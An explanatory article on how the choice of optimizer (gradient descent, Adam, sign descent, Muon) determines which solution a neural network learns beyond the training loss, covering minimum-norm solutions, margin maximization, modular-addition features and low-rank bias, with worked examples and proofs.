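# How optimizers shape what neural networks learn beyond the training loss

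## Why the training loss does not fix the mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It passes an input, such as an image or text, through layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps between them, to produce an output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The *loss* measures error on the training data, and training reduces it. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. An *optimizer* is the rule for changing the weights based on the gradient.

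Each training example places a condition on the weights, and a network can have many more weights than conditions. One equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions, and the solutions for such a network can span many more dimensions. Two networks can therefore fit the training data equally well but differ in *mechanism*, meaning how they compute their outputs: which features of the input they represent, how those features are arranged, and which steps use them. The optimizer helps determine which of these networks training produces. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer changes the kind of solution as well as the speed of reaching one.

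### One equation, two weights

Consider a model with two weights, a and b, that turns an input (p, q) into the output ap + bq. It has one training example: the input (2, 1), with the right answer 5. The loss is half the squared error,

L = ½(2a + b − 5)²,

and it is zero everywhere on the line 2a + b = 5. The weights (2, 1) lie on that line, and so do (0, 5) and (100, −195). By the measure of the loss these are all perfect. Which one training reaches depends on the update rule. Four rules matter most in what follows.

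| Optimizer | Change of the weights | Running quantities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | w ← w − ηg | none |
| Momentum | w ← w − ηm | m ← βm + g |
| Adam | w ← w − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² |
| Muon | W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ | M ← βM + G |

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient at the current weights, and η for the step size, or learning rate. The arrow means "becomes". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction opposite the gradient. It is called stochastic because g usually comes from a small random batch of examples, a minibatch. If every step uses the whole training set, the method is plain gradient descent. Momentum replaces g with m, a running total of past gradients in which older gradients shrink at every step by a factor β somewhat below 1.

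Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, with decay rates β₁ and β₂. Because both averages start at zero, Adam corrects them at step t to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). It then divides m̂ by the square root of v̂, with a tiny constant ε added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Weights with steadily large gradients therefore move at about the same speed as weights with steadily small ones.

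Muon updates a whole weight matrix W at once, using a running total M of its gradients G. The singular value decomposition factors M into UΣVᵀ. V holds perpendicular input directions, U holds the matching perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M connects each pair. Muon drops Σ, so every direction present in M gets a step of the same size. It approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of a matrix polynomial, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which avoids computing the full decomposition. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation restricts the rule to the weight matrices of hidden layers and leaves biases and embeddings to a standard method such as AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A network described as "Muon-trained" is therefore normally trained with both Muon and a standard method.

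With its averages switched off (β₁ = β₂ = 0), Adam's step reduces to g/√g², which is +1 or −1 for each weight. The resulting rule, w ← w − η sign(g), is called *sign descent*, and proofs usually use it as a simplified version of Adam. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that, judging by the current gradient, which step of a fixed size lowers the loss fastest depends on how size is measured. If size means Euclidean length, the best step follows the gradient. If it means the largest change to any single weight, the best step moves every weight by the full allowance, as sign descent does. If it means the most that the change can stretch an input vector (the spectral norm), the best step is along UVᵀ, a result the paper derives for Shampoo, an older relative of Muon.

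### Where the optimizers end

The two-weight model starts at a = b = 0, where the output is 0 and the error is −5. The gradient is the error times the input, −5 × (2, 1) = (−10, −5). With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves to (1, 0.5), where the output is 2.5, and then to (1.5, 0.75), where it is 3.75. The error halves at each step. Every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights stay on the line from the origin through (2, 1), which meets the set of solutions at (2, 1).

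Sign descent uses only the fact that both slopes are negative, so it raises a and b by the same amount at every step. They therefore stay equal, and 2a + b = 5 forces both to 5/3. A fixed step of 0.1 would leave them alternating between 1.6 and 1.7. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves convergence for steps that shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. It also proves that, with one training example, sign descent ends at the solution whose largest weight, in size, is as small as possible. In the two-weight case, if neither weight exceeds s in size, then 2a + b is at most 3s, so s must be at least 5/3.

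| | End point | Training loss | Euclidean length | Largest weight | Output on (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 0 |

The last column matters most to users because it shows that the two models give different answers to a new question, even though they agree perfectly on the training data. The training data doesn't determine which answer is right.

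On this problem, the same result holds for Adam itself, with its averages included but ε left out. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) prove that this version of Adam, started from zero, reaches a solution with weights of equal size whenever a solution with the right pattern of signs exists, as it does here. The slope for a is always twice the slope for b, so the square root of v is also twice as large for a, and the division cancels the difference. The paper also constructs a classification problem on which gradient descent makes no mistakes on new data, while Adam gets close to half of it wrong.

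Muon, however, ends at (2, 1), as gradient descent does. With a single training example, the gradient matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Muon sets that value to 1, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. The two methods can step in different directions only when the gradient matrix has several nonzero singular values that are not all equal.

### Why gradient descent finds the shortest solution

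The result for gradient descent holds for any linear model with squared loss. To prove it, let the training inputs be the vectors x₁, …, xₙ, and suppose that some weights fit all n answers exactly and that gradient descent starts from w = 0.

1. The gradient is e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ, where eᵢ is the current error on example i. Each step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to w, and w is always such a combination.
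2. Let w* be the solution at which descent ends, and w′ any other solution. Both give the same answer on every training input, so their difference z = w′ − w* gives zero on every one of them. In other words, z is perpendicular to all the xᵢ, and hence to w*, which is a combination of them.
3. By Pythagoras, |w′|² = |w*|² + |z|², which is larger than |w*|². So w* is the shortest solution.

In the example, z = (5/3, 5/3) − (2, 1) = (−1/3, 2/3), and the squared lengths are 50/9 = 5 + 5/9.

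The argument depends on step 1, which also holds for minibatch gradients and running totals of gradients, because both are combinations of training inputs. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) finds the same end point with minibatches, with momentum and with any step size that lets training converge. If gradient descent starts somewhere other than zero, it ends at the solution nearest to that starting point. Step 1 fails for sign descent because the vector (1, 1) is not a multiple of (2, 1).

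Gunasekar and colleagues show that, for squared loss, an optimizer does not always end at the solution that is smallest by its own measure of size. They ran steepest descent under a slightly unusual measure of length, with only two training examples and three weights. The end point depended on the step size, and even in the limit of infinitely small steps it was not the smallest solution by that measure. The result for sign descent above depends partly on there being a single example. The least-length result also does not carry over fully to real networks. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an exact match when the training inputs are mutually perpendicular, and approximate matches more generally. For classifiers, the usual losses never quite reach zero,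 the weights grow without end, and gradient descent favours a large margin, where the margin is the smallest score by which the classifier gets any training example right.

### Implicit bias is not a penalty

*Implicit bias* is a systematic preference of the training algorithm among solutions that the loss ranks as equal. One could also get short solutions by asking for them, with a penalty on length written into the loss:

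½(2a + b − 5)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This new loss has a single lowest point, 5/(5 + λ) times (2, 1). For λ = 1 that is about (1.67, 0.83), where the output is 4.17 instead of 5, so the model gives up some accuracy for shorter weights. As λ shrinks towards zero, the lowest point moves to (2, 1). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the same holds for linear models in general: a vanishing penalty and gradient descent from zero pick the same solution. Yet in the second case nobody added anything to the loss, or as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) puts it, "this is not ridge regression", ridge regression being the name for the version with the penalty.

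With the penalty, sign descent with shrinking steps ends at the same point as gradient descent, because the penalized loss has only one lowest point. Without the penalty, the two optimizers end at different points.

The word "algorithm" in the definition has to cover more than the update rule. Zhao also includes the starting point and how the model is parameterized. In the example, we can write a = r² and b = s², then run gradient descent with very small steps on r and s instead of a and b, starting from tiny positive values. The possible fits with non-negative a and b are the same as before. But a weight near zero now moves slowly, in proportion to its size, so the weight with the steeper slope grows much faster than the other. Training ends close to (2.5, 0), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum. The output on (1, −1) is about 2.5, which is the third different answer from the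 same training example and the second from gradient descent.

### Different functions, and different internals

So far, the training loss has left open which function the network learns among those that agree on the training data. Tests on new inputs can reveal how these functions differ, as the input (1, −1) did.

Networks with a hidden layer can also compute *the same function with different internals*. For example, two networks can each compute 2p + q with two hidden units. In one, the units hold p and q, and the output is 2 × p + 1 × q. In the other, the units hold p + q and q − p, and the output is 1.5 × (p + q) − 0.5 × (q − p), which is also 2p + q. The outputs match on every input, so the loss is the same on any data. But each unit in the first network holds a single input, while each unit in the second mixes both. Someone could find this difference by studying individual units, but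 not by studying only the networks' behaviour.

The second network is the first with its hidden coordinates rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) examines this freedom to rotate in general. If a model uses two weight matrices A and B only through the product ABᵀ, then applying any rotation Q to both leaves the product unchanged, since (AQ)(BQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀBᵀ = ABᵀ. The query and key weights in a transformer's attention heads, which determine how much each position in a text draws on each other position, combine in this way. A ReLU layer has less exact freedom, because a rotation would generally change the function. Its units can still be renumbered or rescaled, for example by doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it, without changing the output.

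Internal differences between two models may never show in their behaviour, but further training can make the models behave differently. Singh proves that when two rotated copies of a model are both trained with gradient descent, or both with Muon, they remain rotated copies of each other and compute the same function at every step. Adam has no such guarantee, and in Singh's experiments the copies trained with it computed different functions after the first update.

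This freedom also does not depend on having more weights than data. Qu and colleagues trained networks of 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens (pieces of text), or about twenty per weight, a common ratio for language models. No one expects such a model to reach zero loss, so the picture of a line of perfect solutions fits it poorly. But rotating its query and key weights still leaves the loss unchanged, unless some other part of the architecture fixes the coordinates.

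The two weights at (5/3, 5/3) are equal because the update rule moved both by the same amount at every step. The loss explains why they lie on the line 2a + b = 5, but not where on the line they are. The model still uses both weights, since setting b to zero reduces the output on the training example from 5 to 3.33. A common test of whether a structure matters in a trained network is to remove it and measure the damage. Here, that test would show that the model relies on b, but not that equal weights fit any better than unequal ones. If a structure in a large network is similarly used in every computation but is no better for the loss than alternatives that training could have reached, the loss alone can't explain why the network has that structure instead of one of the alternatives.

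## How gradient descent enlarges the margin

In the two-weight example, training could stop at a solution with zero loss, but the usual losses for classifiers never reach zero. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" to an input x when the score w · x is positive and "no" when it is negative. If we flip the sign of x in every "no" training example, the classifier is correct on an example exactly when its score is positive. The *logistic loss* of an example with score s is log(1 + exp(−s)), which approaches zero as s grows but always stays positive.

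Data are *separable* if some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling such weights doubles every score and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Training can therefore keep increasing the size of the weights forever, but only their direction affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin. This holds for any starting point and any step size below a fixed bound. With squared loss, by contrast, the final weights depend on the starting point.

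### Why the smallest scores take over

1. Each step adds a multiple of every training input xᵢ to w. The multiple is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(sᵢ)), which is close to exp(−sᵢ) once the score sᵢ is large. We can call this the pull of the example.
2. All scores grow without limit. Every pull is positive, and some weights v give every example a positive score, so each step moves w further along v. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every score goes to infinity.
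3. Suppose the direction of w settles at u, so that w is roughly gu, with g growing. Example i then pulls with strength exp(−g(u · xᵢ)). If two examples have scores of 1 and 4 under u, the first pulls exp(3g) times as hard as the second. That is about 20 times at g = 1 and ten trillion times at g = 10. In the end only the examples with the smallest score, the *support vectors*, have any influence.
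4. The other contributions to w become negligible as w grows. In the limit, w points along a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.
5. Such a sum has the largest possible margin. Rescale it to ŵ, whose smallest score is exactly 1, and write ŵ = Σαᵢxᵢ. Since each support vector has score 1, |ŵ|² = Σαᵢ. Any other weights w′ with all scores at least 1 satisfy w′ · ŵ = Σαᵢ(w′ · xᵢ) ≥ Σαᵢ = |ŵ|². Since w′ · ŵ is at most |w′||ŵ|, w′ can't be shorter than ŵ. The shortest weights with a smallest score of 1 also have the largest smallest score for their length.

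Step 3 assumes that the direction of the weights settles. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does by showing that after t steps the weights equal ŵ log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset.

The logarithm comes from the pulls in step 1. The pull from a support vector with score s raises that score at a rate proportional to exp(−s), so each further unit of score takes about 2.7 times as long as the last. The score after t steps is roughly log t. The remainder stays about the same size while the weights grow, so its share of the weights shrinks only as 1/log t. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t.

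### Two points

Suppose gradient descent starts from w = (0, 0) with two "yes" examples, (1, 0) and (4, 4). Both scores are zero, so the first step multiplies each input by ½ and moves w in the direction ½(1, 0) + ½(4, 4) = (2.5, 2). The larger input contributes more because both are multiplied by the same number. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives scores of 1 and 4. No weights of length 1 give a larger minimum score, because the first example's score equals the first weight, which is at most 1.

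The table follows gradient descent with step size 0.1, adding up the losses of the two examples.

| Steps | Weights | Training loss | Angle from (1, 0) | Margin at length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.20) | 0.73 | 38.7° | 0.78 |
| 10 | (0.75, 0.37) | 0.40 | 26° | 0.90 |
| 100 | (2.28, 0.41) | 0.10 | 10° | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | (6.90, 0.41) | 0.001 | 3.4° | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | (11.51, 0.41) | 0.00001 | 2.0° | 0.999 |

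Only the example (4, 4) changes the second weight, and its gradient shrinks so fast that the weight stalls near 0.41. The second weight never shrinks, but the first weight outgrows it. Between 10,000 and a million steps, the loss falls by a factor of 100, but the angle falls by less than half.

The classifier gets both training examples right from the first step, but its answers to other inputs can still change. On the input (1, −2), the score is −0.15 after one step, so the answer is "no". The score turns positive at the tenth step and stays positive.

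### From linear classifiers to networks

Many networks scale predictably with their weights, even though their score isn't a linear function of them. If a ReLU network has L layers and no biases, multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Networks that scale this way are called *homogeneous*, and their margin is the smallest score divided by the L-th power of the length of the weight vector.

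*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies training after the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. It proves that from then on a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, and that the difference between it and the true margin goes to zero. The proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps and, for networks smoother than ReLU networks, ordinary gradient descent. Lyu and Li could not show that the direction of the weights converges, and they give an example of a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that the direction converges for infinitely small steps, under a mild condition that common layer types satisfy.

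However, the limit may not have the largest margin. Lyu and Li prove only that it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the margin problem. These conditions extend step 4 to networks by requiring the weights to be a non-negative combination of the gradients of the smallest scores. For a linear classifier, they guarantee the largest margin, because the same inputs xᵢ also give the scores of any rival w′ in step 5. In a network, the gradient of a score describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, so the conditions can't rule out a better solution further away. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example has zero gradient, so gradient descent never brings it into use, even if using it would enlarge the margin. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) also point to known cases in which a KKT point isn't even the best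 solution among nearby weights.

Most modern networks have biases or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and either one breaks the exact scaling. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the results to networks whose departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than their output. This covers residual connections and many activation functions other than ReLU. Once the loss is low enough, the margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a simplified network that keeps only the part of the output that dominates at large weights. The loss must first fall lower than the homogeneous theory requires, and how low depends on how far the network departs from exact scaling.

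### Each norm has its own margin

The margin depends on how one measures the size of the weights. The previous section described gradient descent, sign descent and the idealized form of Muon as steepest descent under three different norms. For separable classification, the general rule is that *steepest descent under a norm maximizes the margin measured in that norm*. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this rule for linear classifiers and found that the corresponding rule for squared loss fails. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the proof to several classes and to matrix norms, including the spectral norm. Tsilivis and colleagues proved the rule for homogeneous networks under any norm, with infinitely small steps and again only up to KKT points.

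| Optimizer | Size of the weights | Margin it enlarges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | smallest score at fixed length |
| Sign descent | largest single weight | smallest score with every weight capped |
| Spectral descent (idealized Muon) | largest singular value | smallest score with every singular value capped |

Practical optimizers follow the rule less closely. Adam's margin depends on its learning-rate schedule, according to *Watch Your Step* (2026), and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses its bias toward the spectral margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin analysis of both optimizers to networks, also in terms of KKT points.

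The rule can also leave the direction open. On the two points above, sign descent from zero again keeps the two weights equal, so it moves along (1, 1). With no weight larger than 1 in absolute value, the smallest score in this direction is 1, the best possible. But (1, b) also achieves 1 for every b between −0.75 and 1, including (1, 0), so the update rule determines which of these directions training takes. The choice affects predictions on new inputs. On (1, −2), sign descent answers "no" and gradient descent eventually answers "yes". Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, note that several classifiers can likewise share the largest margin under the spectral norm and generalize differently.

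### A margin that fixes the mechanism

The margin determines the direction of the classifiers discussed so far, but in *modular addition* it also determines the network's internal computation. In this task, the network receives a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 7, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 2. Researchers often use the task to study grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training data to generalizing.

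Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on this task in 2023 and found that it used waves. The algorithm places the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p for some whole number k, the *frequency*. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. For each candidate answer c, the algorithm computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise, provided p is prime and k is not a multiple of p. The candidate with the highest score wins.

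With p = 7 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.62, a margin of 0.38. The best wrong answers are different for frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Averaging over every frequency keeps the right answer's score at 1 but gives every wrong answer a score of −0.17, which enlarges the margin to 1.17.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* for a network with one hidden layer, no biases, and units that square their input. Each unit has one weight u for each possible a, one weight v for each b and one weight w for each c, and it adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of c. Expanding the square gives the term 2u_av_b. When the weights are cosines, this product contains the cosine of the sum of their angles, which the algorithm needs. Other units with shifted waves can cancel the unwanted terms.

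The theorem assumes that p is a prime above 2, that the training data contain all p² pairs, and that the network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. Every network with the largest margin then has two properties:

- In each active unit, u, v and w are cosine waves of one shared frequency.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies appears in at least one unit.

A unit keeps to one frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its contribution to the margin. Averaged over all inputs and wrong answers, that contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. If a unit divides its weights evenly between two frequencies while keeping the same length, each strength falls by a factor of √2. Each product of three strengths then falls by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to 71% of the original.

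Morwani and colleagues also construct a network of the same kind that gets every pair right without being sparse in frequency, but its margin is smaller. In this case, a preference for larger margins among networks that all fit the data is enough to determine what each hidden unit computes.

However, the theorem depends on an unusual norm. To compute it, one cubes the Euclidean length of each unit's weights, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. Tripling a unit's weights multiplies its output by 27, so splitting a unit into several smaller copies with the same total output leaves this norm unchanged. Gradient descent instead favours a small Euclidean norm, which splitting a unit increases. Minimizing the two norms could therefore lead to different numbers of units and frequencies.

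The experiments also used an explicit penalty on the norm. An earlier result links training to the theorem by showing that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin at the global minima of the penalized loss approaches the largest possible margin. This does not guarantee that gradient descent finds those minima.

In practice, networks of squaring units trained with a small penalty on this norm closely matched the prediction. They approached the predicted margin, used every frequency and had almost exactly one frequency per unit. ReLU networks trained with an ordinary Euclidean penalty on addition modulo 71 came close to the same pattern, with the strongest frequency typically carrying about 90% of a unit's power. The theorem does not cover the ReLU networks, so their result suggests that the pattern is not limited to networks trained with the special norm, but it does not show that the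 margin causes the pattern.

### The same waves from the order of learning

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive the same features without using a margin. They study two-layer networks trained with squared loss from very small starting weights. Squared loss doesn't drive the weights to grow forever, so they explain the features by what happens at the beginning of training.

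At first every hidden unit is close to zero and contributes almost nothing to the output, so the units hardly affect one another and each responds separately to the error. A small unit changes direction much faster than it changes length, so it turns towards whatever reduces the error fastest before it has grown much. The first unit to grow large causes a sudden drop in the loss. The active units then settle at their best joint fit, and the remaining small units begin to respond to the error that is left. This process repeats, so the loss falls in steps as the network learns one feature at a time.

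For modular addition with squaring units, training a small unit again increases a sum over frequencies of products of three strengths. Kunin and colleagues prove that the only maxima of this sum are single cosine waves. They represent each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern, a more general input than Morwani and colleagues use, and predict that the network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. In an experiment with p = 20 and a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order. In the standard encoding, which has a 1 in the number's position and zeros elsewhere, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no such order.

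Both explanations rest on the same product of three strengths, which comes from the task and the squaring units. They differ on whether single-frequency units win because they give the largest margin at the end of training or because they grow fastest at the start. Both predict waves in the finished network, so the way to tell them apart is to watch the waves form. If the waves appear step by step while the network is still fitting the data, the order of learning explains their origin better. If the network first fits the data with mixed frequencies and later separates them, the margin is the better explanation.

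The account based on order also has gaps. The modular addition analysis assumes that a whole group of units becomes active at once. Kunin and colleagues' scheme is limited to two-layer networks, and they prove that it matches gradient descent only in the case of a much simpler linear model.

### How far from the limit training stops

The margin theorems describe where the weights point after infinitely many steps. In the two-point example, a hundred steps were enough to get within 10° of the limit because the scores, 1 and 4, are far apart. If the scores were 1 and 1.01, the weights would have to reach length 100 before the pulls of the two examples differed by a factor of e. That would take around 10⁴³ steps, because the length grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. A large training set can contain many such near-ties, and gradient descent with a constant step size will not resolve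 them in any practical number of steps.

Even very long training with a constant step size can leave a network with only a small part of the margin it could achieve. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the margin reached about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, more than six times as much, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Optimizers whose step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient can approach their largest margin faster. Fan and colleagues prove that sign descent and spectral descent, with suitably shrinking steps, close the gap to their respective largest margins at a rate of about 1/√t, compared with 1/log t for gradient descent.

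*Position* (2026), a paper on research methods in machine learning, treats the theorem as predicting a trend, in which the margin keeps rising after the training error reaches zero. This is a fair reading, because Lyu and Li's result on the smoothed margin applies from the moment the loss passes the threshold. Soudry and colleagues looked for effects of this trend in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, as the theory predicts, because longer weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. But the held-out error had already fallen from 12.4% to 9.1% between passes 50 and 400, while the network was still making mistakes on the training data, so the late growth of the margin can't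 account for that larger improvement.

The limit of training can be a misleading guide to how well a classifier generalizes when training stops early. Braun and colleagues study spectral descent when some training labels are wrong and each example is a matrix that combines a signal shared across its class with a distinctive pattern of its own. After a single step, the classifier can fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still classify new examples well. Further training moves the weights to a direction that generalizes much worse.

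The theorems require separable data, and the training data for language models is not separable. The same opening words can continue in different ways, so no weights can give every next token in the data the highest score.

Training time is largely not a problem in Morwani and colleagues' experiments, because their penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. Their trained networks came close to the predicted margin. But because of the penalty, the experiments are evidence about its effect at least as much as about gradient descent.

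## Learning directions one at a time or all together: gradient descent and Muon

Kunin and colleagues traced the waves in modular addition to the order in which a network learns its features. For a two-layer linear network, a short calculation gives that order. The network multiplies its input x by a matrix U and then by a matrix V, so its output is VUx. A single matrix W = VU could compute the same function, but training adjusts U and V separately, which changes which parts of W the network learns first.

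### How one direction grows

Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the matrix that fits the data best has two singular values, 3 and 1. The network then has a strong connection and a weak one to learn, each linking one input direction to one output direction. If U and V start out lined up with these directions, the two connections don't affect each other during training. For a connection with target σ:

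1. U contributes a weight a and V contributes a weight b. Their product s = ab is the singular value that the network has learned so far, and this direction adds ½(σ − ab)² to the loss.
2. With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate b(σ − ab) and b at the rate a(σ − ab).
3. By the product rule, s changes at the rate (a² + b²)(σ − s).
4. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal. Then a² + b² = 2s, so ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

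The factor σ − s is the remaining error. The factor s comes from having two layers: the gradient of each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so when both are small, neither moves much. While s is far below σ, it grows like exp(2σt). The solution for all times is

s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) exp(−2σt)),

where s₀ is the starting value. It reaches half its target at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ). Starting from 0.001, that is ln(2999)/6, or about 1.3, for σ = 3, and ln(999)/2, or about 3.5, for σ = 1.

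At t = 2, the two singular values are 2.95 and 0.05. The exact rank of W is 2, but W acts almost entirely along one direction. The *effective rank* measures this concentration. It is exp(−Σ q log q), where each q is a squared singular value divided by the sum of the squares. It would be 2 if the singular values were equal, but here it is 1.003. The loss stays near ½ during this period because W is still missing the weak direction. The weights are close to a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero even though the loss could still fall. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves the general pattern that gradient descent from tiny weights passes close to one saddle after another and gains rank each time. The pattern goes back to work by Saxe and colleagues.

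Small initial weights make this separation possible. A smaller s₀ makes each direction start to rise later, but the rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes about 2.2/σ for any small s₀. When the strong direction is halfway to its target, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its own target with s₀ = 0.001, but 25% with s₀ = 0.1. Small weights also help justify the assumption that U and V line up with the target, because gradient descent aligns small random weights with it early in training.

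Depth also matters, because in a one-layer linear model each direction grows at the rate σ − s, without the extra factor of s. Starting from zero, both directions reach half their targets at the same time, t = 0.69.

### Low rank without a small norm

In this example, the data determine the whole matrix, so training eventually learns both directions. The order affects the final result when the data determine only part of the matrix. In *matrix completion*, the model is trained on some of a matrix's entries and has to fill in the rest. Suppose three entries of a two-by-two matrix are 1 and the fourth, x, is missing. Every x fits the data, but only x = 1 gives a matrix of rank one. Gradient descent from tiny weights ends close to that solution, because the first direction to grow can fit all three entries alone, which leaves no error for a second direction to correct.

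The choice x = 1 also gives the smallest *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from vanishingly small weights always ends at the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and proved this for a restricted class of problems. This would have been a counterpart to the rule for linear models, where gradient descent from zero finds the shortest solution. Arora and colleagues doubted in 2019 that any norm could describe which solution gradient descent finds in matrix factorization. They showed that with L layers the factor s in the growth equation becomes s raised to the power 2 − 2/L, which slows the growth of small singular values even more and strengthens the preference for low rank.

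In 2020, Razin and Cohen found a problem in which a small norm and a low rank conflict. The problem is to fill in the missing top-left entry x of a 2-by-2 matrix. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0.

- The determinant of any exact fit is −1, so none has rank one.
- The smallest nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0. Both singular values are then 1, so the effective rank is as high as it can be.
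- As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1. Every norm increases, and the effective rank falls towards one.

Gradient descent takes the second route if it starts from balanced weights whose product has a positive determinant, such as 0.001 times the identity matrix. With infinitely small steps, the determinant can't change sign, because a singular value shrinks ever more slowly as it nears zero and never reaches it. The product of x and the bottom-right entry therefore stays larger than the product of the other two entries. As the loss approaches zero, those other two entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so x must grow without limit.

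In 2021, Li, Luo and Lyu showed that, under some assumptions, gradient descent on a two-layer model with initial weights approaching zero first reaches a rank-one fit, then adds one direction at a time until it fits the data. They used this to construct counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. The procedure is greedy, so it may not find the lowest possible rank either. The low-rank bias of gradient descent is therefore better explained by its learning strong directions first than by its minimizing a norm. Weight decay also lowers rank, but through a different mechanism.

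### Muon removes the wait

Muon removes both causes of the delay. In the two-layer network, the gradient of U has one singular value per direction, b(σ − ab), which is larger for directions that have a larger error or have already grown. Muon sets all of these values to 1. Without momentum and with an exact decomposition, Muon is spectral descent. In the limit of small steps, a and b then both grow at rate 1 until their product reaches σ. Starting from almost zero, a = b = t, so s = t².

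This equation for s doesn't contain σ, so both directions follow the same curve. The weak direction finishes first, at t = 1, because it only has to reach s = 1, while the strong one continues to s = 3, which it reaches at t = 1.73. The time scales of the two methods are not comparable, so the table compares the methods at points where the strong direction has made the same progress. Both methods start from 0.001.

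| Strong direction (target 3) | Weak direction (target 1), gradient descent | Weak direction (target 1), spectral descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 0.042 | 1 |

Gradient descent goes through a stage in which W is nearly rank one, but spectral descent does not. Under spectral descent, the effective rank of W stays at 2 until the weak direction stops growing, then falls to about 1.4, the value for the target matrix. Spectral descent also avoids the saddle points that slow gradient descent. With steps of finite size, however, it still takes a full-sized step along a direction when the remaining error is tiny. Dragutinović and colleagues observed singular values oscillating around their targets as a result, and adding momentum did not stop this.

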